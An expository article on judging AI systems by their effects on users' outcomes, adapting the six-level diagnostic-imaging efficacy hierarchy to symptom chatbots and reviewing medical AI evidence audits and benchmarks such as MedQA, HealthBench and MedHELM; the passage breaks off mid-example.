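# Evaluating AI by its effects on users' outcomes: the tiers of evidence used for diagnostic tests

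## How diagnostic medicine separates accuracy from benefit

Evaluating an AI system by its effects on users' outcomes means asking whether the people who consult it end up healthier, better taught or better off. Large language models (LLMs) are AI models that produce text and underlie chatbots and many decision aids. Developers usually evaluate them more narrowly, by reporting how much they get right on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A good score is evidence about the answers, but whether anyone benefits also depends on how the user interprets an answer, what the user then does, and whether doing it helps.

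Diagnostic medicine has worked on the gap between accuracy and benefit since the 1970s. A blood test or scan provides information, which helps the patient only if a doctor believes it and acts on it, and the action works. Radiologists and decision researchers therefore sorted the evidence about a test into levels, from the quality of the image to the test's effect on society. With some adaptation, the same levels apply to AI systems that people consult.

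### An early warning that did not lengthen life

CA125 is a protein that doctors measure in women's blood after treatment for ovarian cancer. If the cancer returns, CA125 often rises several months before the woman has symptoms or a doctor can find anything on examination. Rustin, van der Burg and colleagues (2010), in *Early versus delayed treatment of relapsed ovarian cancer*, tested whether this earlier warning benefits patients. They ran a randomised trial, which assigns people to groups by chance so that the groups differ systematically only in what is being tested.

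The investigators enrolled 1,442 women in complete remission after their first chemotherapy and measured their CA125 every three months. Neither the women nor their doctors saw the results. When a woman's reading exceeded twice the upper limit of normal, the investigators assigned her to one of two groups. The 265 women in the first group learned of the rise and started chemotherapy within 28 days. The 264 in the second were not told and started treatment only when symptoms or an examination revealed a relapse. The endpoint, the outcome the trial was designed to compare between groups, was overall survival.

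After a median follow-up of almost five years, 186 women in the early group and 184 in the delayed group had died. Median survival was 25.7 months with early treatment and 27.1 months with delayed treatment. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death in the two groups, was 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.20. The death rate with early treatment could therefore plausibly be up to a fifth lower or a fifth higher, but the estimate itself shows almost no difference. Quality of life declined faster in the women who started treatment sooner, as Coleman points out in *Early Detection and Treatment of Ovarian Cancer Improves Outcome*, a commentary for clinicians.

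These results are not evidence that CA125 is poor at detecting relapse, since every woman in both groups had the same test, with the same accuracy, and the groups differed only in whether anyone acted on it. The earlier warning did not improve survival because treatment worked no better when it started earlier, which no study of the test's accuracy could have shown, however large.

### Scanners spread before anyone had measured benefit

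The computed tomography (CT) scanner, which builds images of slices through the body from X-ray measurements, forced radiology to confront the difference between accuracy and benefit. It reached the United States in 1973. The Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's agency for studying new technology, reported in *Policy Implications of the Computed Tomography (CT) Scanner* (1978) that American hospitals and clinics had installed at least 400 scanners in less than four years, at about half a million dollars each. They did so before anyone had completed well-designed studies of efficacy. The National Institutes of Health had started a trial in 1973, but the scanners spread while the data were still coming in.

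By mid-1977 there was a good deal of evidence on how well head scanners worked, but very little on how they affected treatment and health. The scanners ran reliably, and in most published studies they gave accurate diagnoses for 80 to 100% of patients. The agency's staff found one study of how head scans affected treatment plans, in which researchers interviewed doctors before and after scans of 194 patients. The doctors changed the plan for 19% of them, or 15% when the researchers counted only patients who still had a chance of improving. The one study of outcomes compared patients with head injuries at a London hospital in the year before its scanner arrived and the year after. Exploratory surgery fell from 33% of patients to 2%, but mortality stayed the same, and the researchers did not check whether the two groups of patients were similar.

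CT was still useful because it let many patients avoid pneumoencephalography, a procedure in which a doctor injected air into the spinal canal and which meant four to ten days in hospital. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that avoiding such procedures would itself benefit patients, and its staff judged CT better studied than most devices at the same stage. However, a hospital considering a scanner in 1976 could look up how often the images were right but not whether patients benefited.

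In the National Academies' *Rationale for Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, a chapter of a 1989 monograph, physicians were still complaining, after the CT boom, that hospitals adopted new devices before anyone had properly measured their effects on care. This may be partly because of how radiologists saw their job. Thornbury (1994), in *Clinical Efficacy of Diagnostic-Imaging*, described the field's traditional goal as producing images of the highest technical quality, and contrasted it with the goal of the wider system that the images serve, which is effective treatment.

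### From three questions to six levels

Radiologists had begun to look for a remedy before the CT scanner arrived. In 1972 the American College of Radiology set up a committee on efficacy under Lee Lusted. It distinguished three kinds of efficacy in an X-ray examination: how it changes the probability of a diagnosis, how it changes the planned treatment, and whether it leaves the patient better off. *Proposals for a Phased Evaluation of Medical Tests* (Lijmer, Leeflang and Bossuyt, 2009) traces most later schemes to the committee's work. The physician Harvey Fineberg and his coworkers, who studied CT in the same decade, used five levels. The lowest two were technical capability and diagnostic accuracy, and the next three were whether the scan replaced other diagnostic procedures, whether it affected therapy, and whether it improved health. In 1986 Guyatt and colleagues at McMaster University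 proposed their own stepwise evaluation and strongly urged the use of randomised trials.

The version that lasted comes from *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991), published in a journal issue in Lusted's memory. It includes Lusted's three questions as levels 3, 4 and 5. Levels 1 and 2 cover the quality of the image and its accuracy, and level 6 covers the effects on society.

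| Level | What it concerns | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical efficacy | Quality of the images | Resolution, contrast, reproducibility |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy efficacy | Whether readings of the images are right | Sensitivity, specificity |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking efficacy | Whether the information changes the referring doctor's view of the diagnosis | Doctor's estimate of the probability of disease before and after; share of cases in which the image helped |
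| 4. Therapeutic efficacy | Whether it changes the plan for the patient | Share of cases in which the intended treatment changed; procedures avoided |
| 5. Patient outcome efficacy | Whether patients are better off | Survival, illness, quality of life |
| 6. Societal efficacy | Whether the benefits justify the costs to society | Cost per quality-adjusted life year, a year of life weighted by how good the patient's health is |

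The two measures at level 2 are sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags (true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives). Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears (true negatives divided by the sum of true negatives and false positives). The National Academies chapter gives an example of poor performance on each. A blood marker that doctors had used widely to diagnose colorectal cancer may have a sensitivity as low as 30% for early cases. Early studies of a heart scan for coronary artery disease put its specificity at 93%, but their patients had been selected in a way that made the test look more accurate. Later work put the specificity at 49%, which means that about half the people without the disease would get a false alarm.

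Both measures require knowing who really has the disease. To determine this, researchers choose a reference standard whose result they treat as the truth, often a more invasive test, an operation or an autopsy. Measured accuracy depends a good deal on this choice. In one early CT study that the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed, autopsies at least partly confirmed the scan's diagnosis in 88% of patients and completely confirmed it in 55%. When the researchers counted lesions instead of patients, the scans had shown only a third of the lesions that pathologists found.

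Level 3 is harder to measure because it concerns what a doctor thinks. Fryback and Thornbury had both tried to measure it in a study at the University of Michigan in 1972 and 1973, which supported the work of Lusted's committee. The researchers asked doctors for their diagnosis, and how sure they were of it, before and after an X-ray of the urinary tract, and turned the change into a likelihood ratio. If a doctor puts the chance of a kidney tumour at 20% before the X-ray and 60% after it, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, a factor of six. The logarithm of that factor expresses how far the doctor's opinion moved. The researchers had also wanted to measure how much the X-ray affected treatment, but they couldn't, because the doctors would not commit to a treatment for a patient with, say, blood in the urine who had not yet had the X-ray.

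Lijmer and colleagues emphasize a deeper problem with the measure. The log likelihood ratio records how much a doctor's estimate of the probability of disease changes, and a doctor can confidently change it in the wrong direction. A doctor who ignores a result may be making a mistake or may have a good reason. Results at levels 3 and 4 are primarily about the doctors in the study, and only indirectly about the test.

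### Necessary but not sufficient

What holds the six levels together is a claim about logic. Fryback and Thornbury held that efficacy at each lower level is necessary for efficacy at the levels above it, and not sufficient. The first half is easiest to see from the bottom. Nobody can read a hopelessly blurred image accurately. If readings are no better than guesses, a doctor has no reason to revise a diagnosis because of them; if the doctor's thinking stays the same, so does the treatment; and a patient who gets the same treatment can expect the same outcome. (The word "necessary" is too strong for some cases, and Lijmer and colleagues deny that accuracy studies are always needed to show a benefit.)

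The second half is that a test's success can stop at any level, and tests have stopped at several. Randomised trials found that emergency endoscopy of the stomach helped physicians learn more about the cause of acute bleeding, but patients had just as many operations, stayed in hospital just as long and died just as often. Magnetic resonance imaging showed the brain lesions of multiple sclerosis better than any earlier method. According to the National Academies chapter, however, no effective therapy existed at the time, and the extent of the lesions played no part in choosing treatment. CA125 got further than either, because the trial's protocol guaranteed that a positive result changed the treatment, but that change did not benefit patients.

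Electronic monitoring of the baby's heart during labour gave doctors extra information that may have done harm. The monitors were accurate and hospitals adopted them early. Comparative studies later found that listening to the heartbeat at intervals gave equivalent results for mother and child, while routine electronic monitoring may lead to more operative deliveries. A test can therefore pass level 4 by changing what doctors do, yet leave patients no better off or slightly worse.

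A test doesn't have to pass one level before researchers study it at the next. They can go straight to a trial with survival as its endpoint. If the trial shows no benefit, studies at the middle levels may then show which step failed. If the problem is a habit of the doctors, it is often easier to change than the test. Several authors did treat the levels as a sequence, drawing a parallel with the phases of drug trials. Lijmer and colleagues, who compared 19 schemes published between 1978 and 2007, think this is a bad idea and point out that neither Lusted's committee nor Fryback and Thornbury had proposed it.

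### Counting the evidence on radiology AI

Researchers first applied the levels to AI on a large scale with software that reads medical images. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) listed 100 AI products on the market as of April 2020 with the CE mark, the certification a medical device needs for sale in Europe. They searched PubMed, by product and company name, and the vendors' websites for every peer-reviewed paper on each product. They counted a paper if it named the product or its maker and reported the software's efficacy on human data that the developers had not used for training. They found no such paper for 64 of the 100 products.

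The team sorted the 237 papers on the 36 products by a modified version of the six levels. Level 2 covered the software's performance on its own, and level 3 covered its added value for diagnosis, typically shown by comparing radiologists' performance with and without it. A paper that addressed several levels counted at each. Accuracy was addressed in 153 papers (65%), while 64 (27%), covering only 18 of the products, reached level 3 or higher.

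Three years later, two of the same researchers repeated the exercise with new colleagues. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) covered 173 products, and papers published up to March 2023.

| | 2020 audit | 2023 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with any peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
| Papers sorted by level | 237 | 421 (new since 2020) |
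| Papers at level 1 | 23% | 30% |
| Papers at level 2 | 65% | 57% |
| Papers at levels 3 to 6 | 22% | 24% |
| Products with a paper at levels 3 to 6 | 18% | 31% |

Companies and researchers were publishing more. Among the 85 products that appear in both audits, the share with no evidence fell from 61% to 19%. But the mix of studies hardly shifted toward higher levels of evidence. The share of accuracy papers fell slightly, though the change was not statistically significant. Most of that share went to level 1, the only level with a statistically significant increase. Prospective studies, which follow patients forward from the start of the research, made up 19% of the first set of papers and 16% of the second.

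The steady share of papers at levels 3 to 6 is less certain than it looks. Antonissen and colleagues counted 53 of the 237 earlier papers at these levels, which is the 22% in the table, whereas van Leeuwen and colleagues had counted 64 of the same 237, or 27%. The difference between these counts is larger than the change between 2020 and 2023. By either count, about a quarter of the papers are at these levels.

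A more serious difficulty is that the upper group, levels 3 to 6, can include studies that could not have affected any patient's care. In Fryback and Thornbury's original scheme, level 2 included the accuracy of people interpreting images, and level 3 covered changes in the referring doctor's thinking about a patient. The modified scheme assigns level 3 to an experiment in which radiologists read old scans with and without the software, so that experiment falls in the same group as a trial with survival as its endpoint.

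A narrower audit, *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026), reported each level separately for 16 products that analyse lung nodules, small spots on a scan that may be early cancers. Of the 60 studies it found, 42 examined accuracy, 15 examined diagnostic thinking, and one examined decisions about patients' care. None examined patient outcomes or costs to society. Lung nodules may not be typical, since two large studies of AI in breast cancer screening appeared after the 2023 audit had closed. Antonissen and colleagues single them out as high-level evidence of a kind still rare elsewhere in radiology.

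Counts like these also classify papers by the question studied, regardless of the result. A trial that found no effect on survival would be a level 5 paper, as would one that found a large effect, and a small study by the vendor counts the same as a large independent one. The word "potential" is therefore an important qualification when van Leeuwen and colleagues conclude that 18 products "have demonstrated (potential) clinical impact". A company with no published paper may still have evidence, since manufacturers submit clinical data for European certification that the public cannot see.

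Finally, a hospital cannot use a tally by level to determine which level a given product needs to reach. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think that depends on what the product does. They argue that if the software only takes a measurement that a radiologist would otherwise take, good accuracy may be enough, and a trial of patient outcomes might do little except raise the price.

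## Six tiers of evidence for an AI system that people consult

The six levels need only modest changes to fit an AI system. The 1991 model involves a radiologist and a referring doctor, but a chatbot produces its answer alone, and its user may be a doctor, a student or someone with a headache. Level 2 therefore measures the accuracy of the system's answers, level 3 the user's judgement, and level 4 the user's action. The resulting six tiers form a chain from technical function to the effect on society.

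### A symptom chatbot, tier by tier

A chatbot that advises people on their symptoms is a good running example because many people already use one. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which presents a benchmark for such advice, cites a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

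Suppose a man describes a sudden, severe headache to such a chatbot. Tier 1 concerns whether it responds at all, and whether it would give the same advice if he sent the same message again. If it tells him to go to an emergency department now, whether that advice is right is a tier 2 question. He may read the advice and still conclude that he has a migraine (tier 3), or he may accept that the headache is urgent but wait until morning (tier 4). If he goes, he benefits only if the doctors find something that they can treat better because they found it early (tier 5). People with harmless headaches may also get this advice and fill the waiting room (tier 6).

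| Tier | Question | What to measure | On whom | Comparator | Weakest design that can answer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical function | Does the chatbot run reliably and give consistent advice? | Outages, response time, agreement between repeated runs | The software alone | A requirement set in advance, or the previous version | Repeated runs of the same messages on one fixed version |
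| 2. Answer accuracy | Is its advice right? | Share of emergencies it sends to hospital; share of minor complaints it leaves at home | Written cases, with no user | Doctors or nurses judging the same cases; other chatbots | A single test on new cases, scored against a reference standard |
| 3. User's judgement | Do users form a better view of what may be wrong and how urgent it is? | The condition and urgency that users name | Members of the public, given written scenarios | Web search, or whatever they would otherwise use | A randomised experiment with scenarios |
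| 4. User's action | Do users seek the right care at the right time? | Visits, calls and delays, from records or follow-up | People with symptoms of their own | Their usual sources of advice | A randomised trial with short follow-up |
| 5. User's outcome | Do users end up healthier? | Recovery, complications, quality of life, harm from delay | People with symptoms of their own | Their usual sources of advice | A randomised trial long enough for outcomes to appear |
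| 6. Effect on society | Do the benefits justify the costs and side effects? | Cost per quality-adjusted life year, crowding, who gains and who loses | Everyone in a region or health system | Similar regions without the chatbot | An economic model built on tier 5 results, with data on demand for care |

Tier 1 takes more work for a language model than for most software, because the same message can produce different answers. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends running each case several times and holding fixed the settings that control randomness. It also lists response time, outages and behaviour under heavy load as things to measure. If a chatbot sends the man with the headache to hospital on four runs out of five, an average over hundreds of cases can easily hide the run in which it didn't.

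At tier 2, a single accuracy figure can hide errors in opposite directions. *CARE-Bench* cites a study in which Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, on written cases. The tool advised too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of non-urgent cases suited to care at home. Too little urgency can harm the user, while too much adds avoidable demand to emergency departments, where crowding is associated with delays and worse outcomes for other patients.

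From tier 3 upward, a study needs to compare people who have the chatbot with people who do what they would have done without it. Comparing the chatbot with doctors or rival models is no longer enough. McKinney and colleagues list three comparisons common in clinical trials: physicians against an LLM, physicians with an LLM against physicians without one, and an LLM alone against an LLM with a physician. Only the second shows what access to the LLM adds.

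Written scenarios can serve for tier 3, since people can form a view about an invented patient, but they are a poor guide to tier 4. Someone who says an invented patient should go to hospital does not have to find a babysitter or worry about the bill. For tier 4, researchers have to study people with symptoms of their own and find out later what they did.

The choice of design at tier 5 is more contentious. In *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)*, Boverhof, Redekop and colleagues (2024) regard cohort studies, which follow people who did and did not receive an intervention, as a viable alternative to randomised trials, but say they need careful design to deal with differences between the groups. Those differences are likely to be large for a symptom chatbot, because people who consult it may be sicker or more anxious than people who don't, and both affect health and the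 use of care. A randomised trial is therefore the safer minimum. McKinney and colleagues point out that even in a trial, researchers must choose between endpoints they can clearly attribute to the LLM and endpoints that matter more, such as mortality, but have many other causes.

### Where the analogy with a scan strains

A radiographer positions the patient and follows a protocol, but a chatbot's user writes the input and may leave out an important detail. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affects accuracy. They built a symptom chatbot on Google's Gemini model and offered it through the Fitbit app, where 13,917 people described their symptoms. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One version let the user guide the conversation. The other four asked follow-up questions to get more information, using either standard medical history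 questions or questions that the model chose.

The researchers scored the versions against diagnoses that participants reported having received from a healthcare provider. They counted an answer as accurate if the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the right one. The versions that asked follow-up questions were on average 28% more accurate than the user-guided version. The difference between using standard questions (78% accurate) and letting the model choose its own (72%) was not statistically significant.

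Accuracy therefore depends on the conversation as well as on the model. Tier 2 covers accuracy on cases written up in full. Accuracy on what users actually type is a separate measure, and if it is lower, some of the benefit is lost before anyone reads the answer. It still measures only the answers, so we cannot tell from SymptomAI's results whether participants made better decisions or recovered sooner.

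The user of a symptom chatbot is usually also the patient, so there is no clinician to catch a wrong answer before the user acts on it. In radiology and pathology, a clinician receives the report and may notice an error. Evans and Snead (2024), in *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology*, cite a study of pathologists' errors that counted near misses in 5% of non-gynaecological cases, meaning that the clinician intervened before harm occurred or did not act on the wrong diagnosis.

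A scan also has a specific purpose, such as finding a blocked artery, whereas people use a general assistant for many purposes. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a study of how patients use LLMs over time, found that the role of the LLM kept changing. Participants used LLMs to judge whether symptoms needed attention, to compare three surgical options and to get guidance after an operation. Van Leeuwen and colleagues hold that the level of evidence needed depends on intended use. If so, evaluators of a general assistant have to set that level separately for each use, and a good result on judging symptoms is weak evidence about comparing surgical options.

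Models also change faster than scanners. McKinney and colleagues suggest that evaluators specify a locked version of a model instead of one that its developer keeps updating. This makes a study easier to interpret, but by the time the study is published, the public may be using a different one. Even a locked model can lose accuracy if the data it receives change, which is called model drift. Boverhof and colleagues warn that drift could make a long randomised trial less relevant by the time it ends.

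This problem is much worse at the higher tiers. Developers can repeat tests at tiers 1 and 2 for every new version because those tests don't need users. A trial of health outcomes takes too long to repeat that often, so anyone who relies on an old trial has to assume that the new version gives similar advice and that people respond to it in a similar way. Researchers can compare the advice by running both versions on the same cases, but they need users to check how people respond, which may well change if the answers are longer or more confident.

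Finally, some AI systems, called agents, plan and carry out a series of steps without waiting for the user. For instance, an agent might find a clinic and book an urgent appointment. Tiers 3 and 4 then merge, because the agent doesn't have to convince anyone before it acts. The user can no longer misread or ignore good advice, or stop the agent from acting on bad advice, though the patient still has to attend the appointment. Evaluators have to measure what the agent did, and McKinney and colleagues list several benchmarks for medical agents, including one built around a virtual patient-record system. If the agent must ask permission before each step, the user's judgement about whether to approve it becomes a separate tier again.

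### Other ways to divide the evidence

Several groups have divided the levels differently. In radiology, van Leeuwen and colleagues kept the 1991 model's six levels but split level 1 in two, while Boverhof and colleagues' RADAR scheme has seven levels. *Critical Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Imaging Tools* (Pham, Hill and colleagues, 2023) proposed seven levels of evidence on behalf of a working group of the American neuroradiology societies.

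Two further schemes, both from general AI evaluation, correspond only approximately to the six tiers. The Google DeepMind paper *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers. The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has three levels of testing.

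| Tier | Radiology audits | RADAR | Neuroradiology societies | DeepMind's layers | NIST's ARIA pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical function | 1t, 1c | 1 | 6 (fit with hospital IT) | Capability | – |
| 2. Answer accuracy | 2 | 2 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | Capability | Model testing, red teaming |
| 3. User's judgement | 3 | 3 | – | Human interaction | Field testing |
| 4. User's action | 4 | 4 | – | Human interaction | Field testing (intentions only) |
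| 5. User's outcome | 5 | 5 | 1 | Human interaction | – |
| 6. Effect on society | 6 | 6 | 1 (costs only) | Systemic impact | – |
| Outside the tiers | – | 7 (local value) | 7 (legal compliance) | – | – |

Van Leeuwen and colleagues split level 1 into whether the software works (1t) and whether its output looks clinically relevant (1c). Level 1t covers reproducibility and error rates, and level 1c covers early signs of usefulness, such as a correlation with an established method. For the symptom chatbot, a 1c study might show that its urgency ratings correlate with those of experienced nurses. That would be weaker evidence than accuracy, because the ratings could correlate perfectly with the nurses' and still all be one step too low. Evans and Snead applied the split to AI for pathology and assigned level 2 to the measurements that researchers usually report. In both fields the scheme assumes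 that the user is a specialist, and it has no step for how a layperson describes the problem.

RADAR has the same gap, but adds a level that covers whether benefits found elsewhere carry over to a particular hospital. Boverhof and colleagues give the example of software that detects strokes. The radiology department may pay for it while the neurology department gets most of the benefit, which can lead to a funding dispute that no trial would reveal. They suggest assessing local value by analysing the effect on the hospital's budget and having local staff score the software on several criteria. They also describe introducing the software gradually, first in "shadow mode", where its output does not affect care, then with a few clinicians, and then across the hospital with continued monitoring.

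Local value matters for chatbots too, since "see your doctor tomorrow" is useful advice only where people can get an appointment. But it is a question at every tier rather than a further step after the effect on society. A hospital's scanners can reduce accuracy, its staff can ignore the output, and its patients can differ from those in the trials. Boverhof and colleagues also want decision-makers to go through the levels in order, which Lijmer and colleagues had advised against for medical tests in general.

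The neuroradiology scheme by Pham and colleagues runs from level 7, the lowest, to level 1, the highest, and most of its levels measure something different from the diagnostic-test tiers. The lowest levels require legal compliance and a plan for fitting the product into the hospital's computer systems. The next levels depend mainly on how many studies there are and who did them. A product reaches level 5 with one retrospective study, level 4 with two from the same institution, and level 3 when at least one of two comes from an independent institution. Level 2 requires at least two studies from independent institutions and a process for improving the model after release. Level 1 requires a prospective study, a randomised trial or a meta-analysis that shows potential for better care, better health or lower costs.

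A vendor can therefore move from level 5 to level 2 largely by testing accuracy again in more hospitals. This is worth doing, because software often performs worse on data from a new hospital, and the other schemes have no separate level for independent replication. However, the scheme has no level between accuracy and clinical benefit for studies of whether radiologists ignored the output or changed their reports without any change in treatment.

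*Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) also sorts evidence by how widely it applies. The first of its three layers is scores on a standard test, the second is knowledge about one setting, and the third is findings that hold across organisations and over time. A result about users' judgement could fall in the second or third layer, depending on how many sites took part.

Weidinger and colleagues' layers are closer to a chain of effects, but they designed them to find harm. In their example, misinformation, tests of capability can show how often a model produces false statements. Whether people believe those statements depends on who is reading and how the application presents them, which belongs to the human interaction layer. The effect on public trust depends on institutions such as fact-checkers and belongs to the systemic impact layer. When Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations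 they knew of in October 2023, most tested capability, and few evaluated human interaction or systemic impact.

They say that their layers are neither sequential nor dependent on one another, which seems to conflict with Fryback and Thornbury's claim that each level is necessary for the next. The difference is partly due to their focus on safety. A chatbot whose answers are no better than guesses can certainly damage its users' health, though it can hardly improve it. Failure at a low tier therefore rules out most benefits but not harms, so a safety evaluator still has to test the higher tiers. The drawback of having only three layers is that human interaction has to cover what users believe, what they do and what happens to them. A study of whether people trust a chatbot too much and a study of whether they become lonelier would both count as human interaction.

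ARIA's design comes closest to separating these steps. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, describe a system's output as "only the first step in a chain of events". Evaluators also need to know whether people will be exposed to a possible impact, how they will interpret the output and act on it, and what effect will follow. This is nearly the sequence from tier 2 to tier 5. But the programme's three levels of testing differ mainly in who uses the system and why. In model testing, NIST's staff run scripted prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the application misbehave. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary task.

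*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. One of its three scenarios, a meal planner, represented the risks of personalised advice. The scripted prompts included a request for a barbecue menu that allowed for a nut allergy. Red teamers tried to get recipes with prohibited ingredients, and field testers planned a meal around their own diet or preferences. NIST then combined trained annotators' judgements with the testers' questionnaires into a risk score from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk.

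The three kinds of testing could give quite different results for the same application. In the examples that NIST (2025) published, one meal planner scored 6.3 in model testing and 2.8 in field testing, while an application for discussing television series without spoilers scored 2.3 and 4.3. The meal planner looked riskier with scripted prompts than in ordinary use, while the television application looked safer. These are pilot scores, and *Branching Out* (2025), which explains how NIST combined them, warns that they do not yet account for measurement uncertainty.

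NIST had planned for field testing to show whether, how often and for whom an interaction had a good or bad impact. The pilot's questionnaires met only part of that aim. Testers reported how accurate and complete the information seemed, whether they trusted the application, and how likely they were to prepare the recommended meal. The first two are evidence about the user's judgement, and the last is a stated intention. Testers answered straight after the task, before they could have cooked the meal or found out whether it was safe for them to eat.

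## What an accuracy score measures

An accuracy score is the share of test cases for which a system's answer matches the one the testers treat as right. It is the usual evidence at tier 2. What a score of 90% means for a hospital or a patient depends on how the testers wrote the cases, decided on the right answers and scored the output.

### How testers produce a score

MedQA is a benchmark of exam questions that researchers still use to compare medical AI. Jin, Pan and colleagues (*What Disease does this Patient Have?*, 2020) collected the questions from real and mock medical licensing exams that were free online. For the American part, they removed duplicates, shuffled the answer options and deleted one wrong option at random, leaving four per question. They set aside 1,273 of the 12,723 questions for testing. A model gets a point for each question where it picks the answer in the exam's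 key. Random guessing would score 25%, and the best system in 2020 scored 36.7%.

One MedQA question describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days. It gives his sexual history, diabetes, temperature, blood pressure, examination findings and the results of three urine tests, which a doctor would normally have to gather by interviewing him, examining him and deciding which tests to order. The model has to choose between chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis, and one of the four is guaranteed to be right. A MedQA score therefore estimates the chance that a model answers correctly when it gets a complete, tidy case from the same pool of questions, whereas a man typing into a chatbot might mention only the pain.

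Even multiple-choice scoring can go wrong. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 61 models on 30 open medical benchmarks. In early tests, the grading program marked correct answers wrong because the model had ignored the required format. GPT-5.1, one of the strongest models tested, sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt specified a short answer. The researchers rewrote the program to accept an option's letter, its text or both.

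Free-text answers need a different method. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*). The doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for good replies (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). Another model, GPT-4.1, checks each reply against the criteria and awards points. A score of 60% means that the replies earned 60% of the available points, not that 60% of them were right.

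MedHELM, from a team led by Stanford researchers, combines 37 benchmarks that cover clinical decisions, medical notes, messages to patients, research and administration. Bedi, Cui and colleagues had 29 clinicians review the list of tasks (*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, 2026). They withhold 14 of the datasets, partly to protect patients and partly to keep the cases out of models' training data. For free-text tasks, a jury of three LLMs rates each answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity. On a sample of 56 answers, the correlation between the jury's ratings and clinicians' ratings was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The clinicians' correlation with one another was 0.43, so the jury is about as good as one more clinician, though neither figure is high.

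### Inconsistent answers, refusals and different products

An average score can also hide inconsistency between runs, which is a tier 1 problem. HealthBench checks for this by scoring a model on its least helpful response. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that performance fell by a third on this measure, even though the leading models had doubled their average scores within a year. Warner and colleagues found another kind of inconsistency, most common in smaller models, in which a model's choice depended on the order of the options.

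A model's score may also not apply to the product people use. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark built on clinicians' conversations, but 59.0 when run inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* notes that it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark. Doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI wrote the benchmark and sells the product, though it has published the data so others can check.

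### Recent scores

A 2026 *Nature Medicine* study by a team from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared three general models with two products made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The team used 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench items and 100 queries that doctors had sent to an AI tool at NYU Langone in their daily work. Twelve doctors rated the answers to the 100 queries from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. The scores below come from *Medicine*, Dennstädt's report for the German news site heise.

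| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google's AI search summaries | – | – | 3.27 |

The general models did better on all three tests, and on the doctors' own queries the specialised products did no better than Google's search summaries. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. Claude and OpenEvidence are 14 points apart on HealthBench but only three questions out of 500 apart on MedQA, well within the margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points for a score near 90%. The doctors' ratings showed no statistically significant difference in safety between any of the systems.

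UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of the real queries, while the general models refused between 1% and 3%. Refusing may be the right response to a question that a system can't answer well, so an evaluation should report refusals separately from wrong answers. The researchers suggested that hospitals develop models on their own data and use general models for less sensitive tasks, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

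MedHELM's results show how much accuracy varies by task. Bedi and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 for communicating with patients, from 0.63 to 0.77 for supporting clinical decisions, and from 0.53 to 0.63 for administration. All nine models had trouble with medical calculations and billing codes.

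The headline figure on MedHELM's public leaderboard is a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that a model wins. On 5 February 2026, GPT-5 was first with 0.703, according to Good Judgment Open's forecasting question *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026). This means that GPT-5 won about 70% of its comparisons, not that it was right 70% of the time. A model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison, so it can fall when a better one is added, even if the model's own answers stay the same.

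### The mix of cases

Suppose a symptom chatbot has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90% for emergencies. Its developers test it on 1,000 written cases, half of them emergencies. The chatbot advises going to hospital in 450 of the 500 emergencies and in 50 of the 500 other cases. It is right 450 of the 500 times it gives that advice, or 90%.

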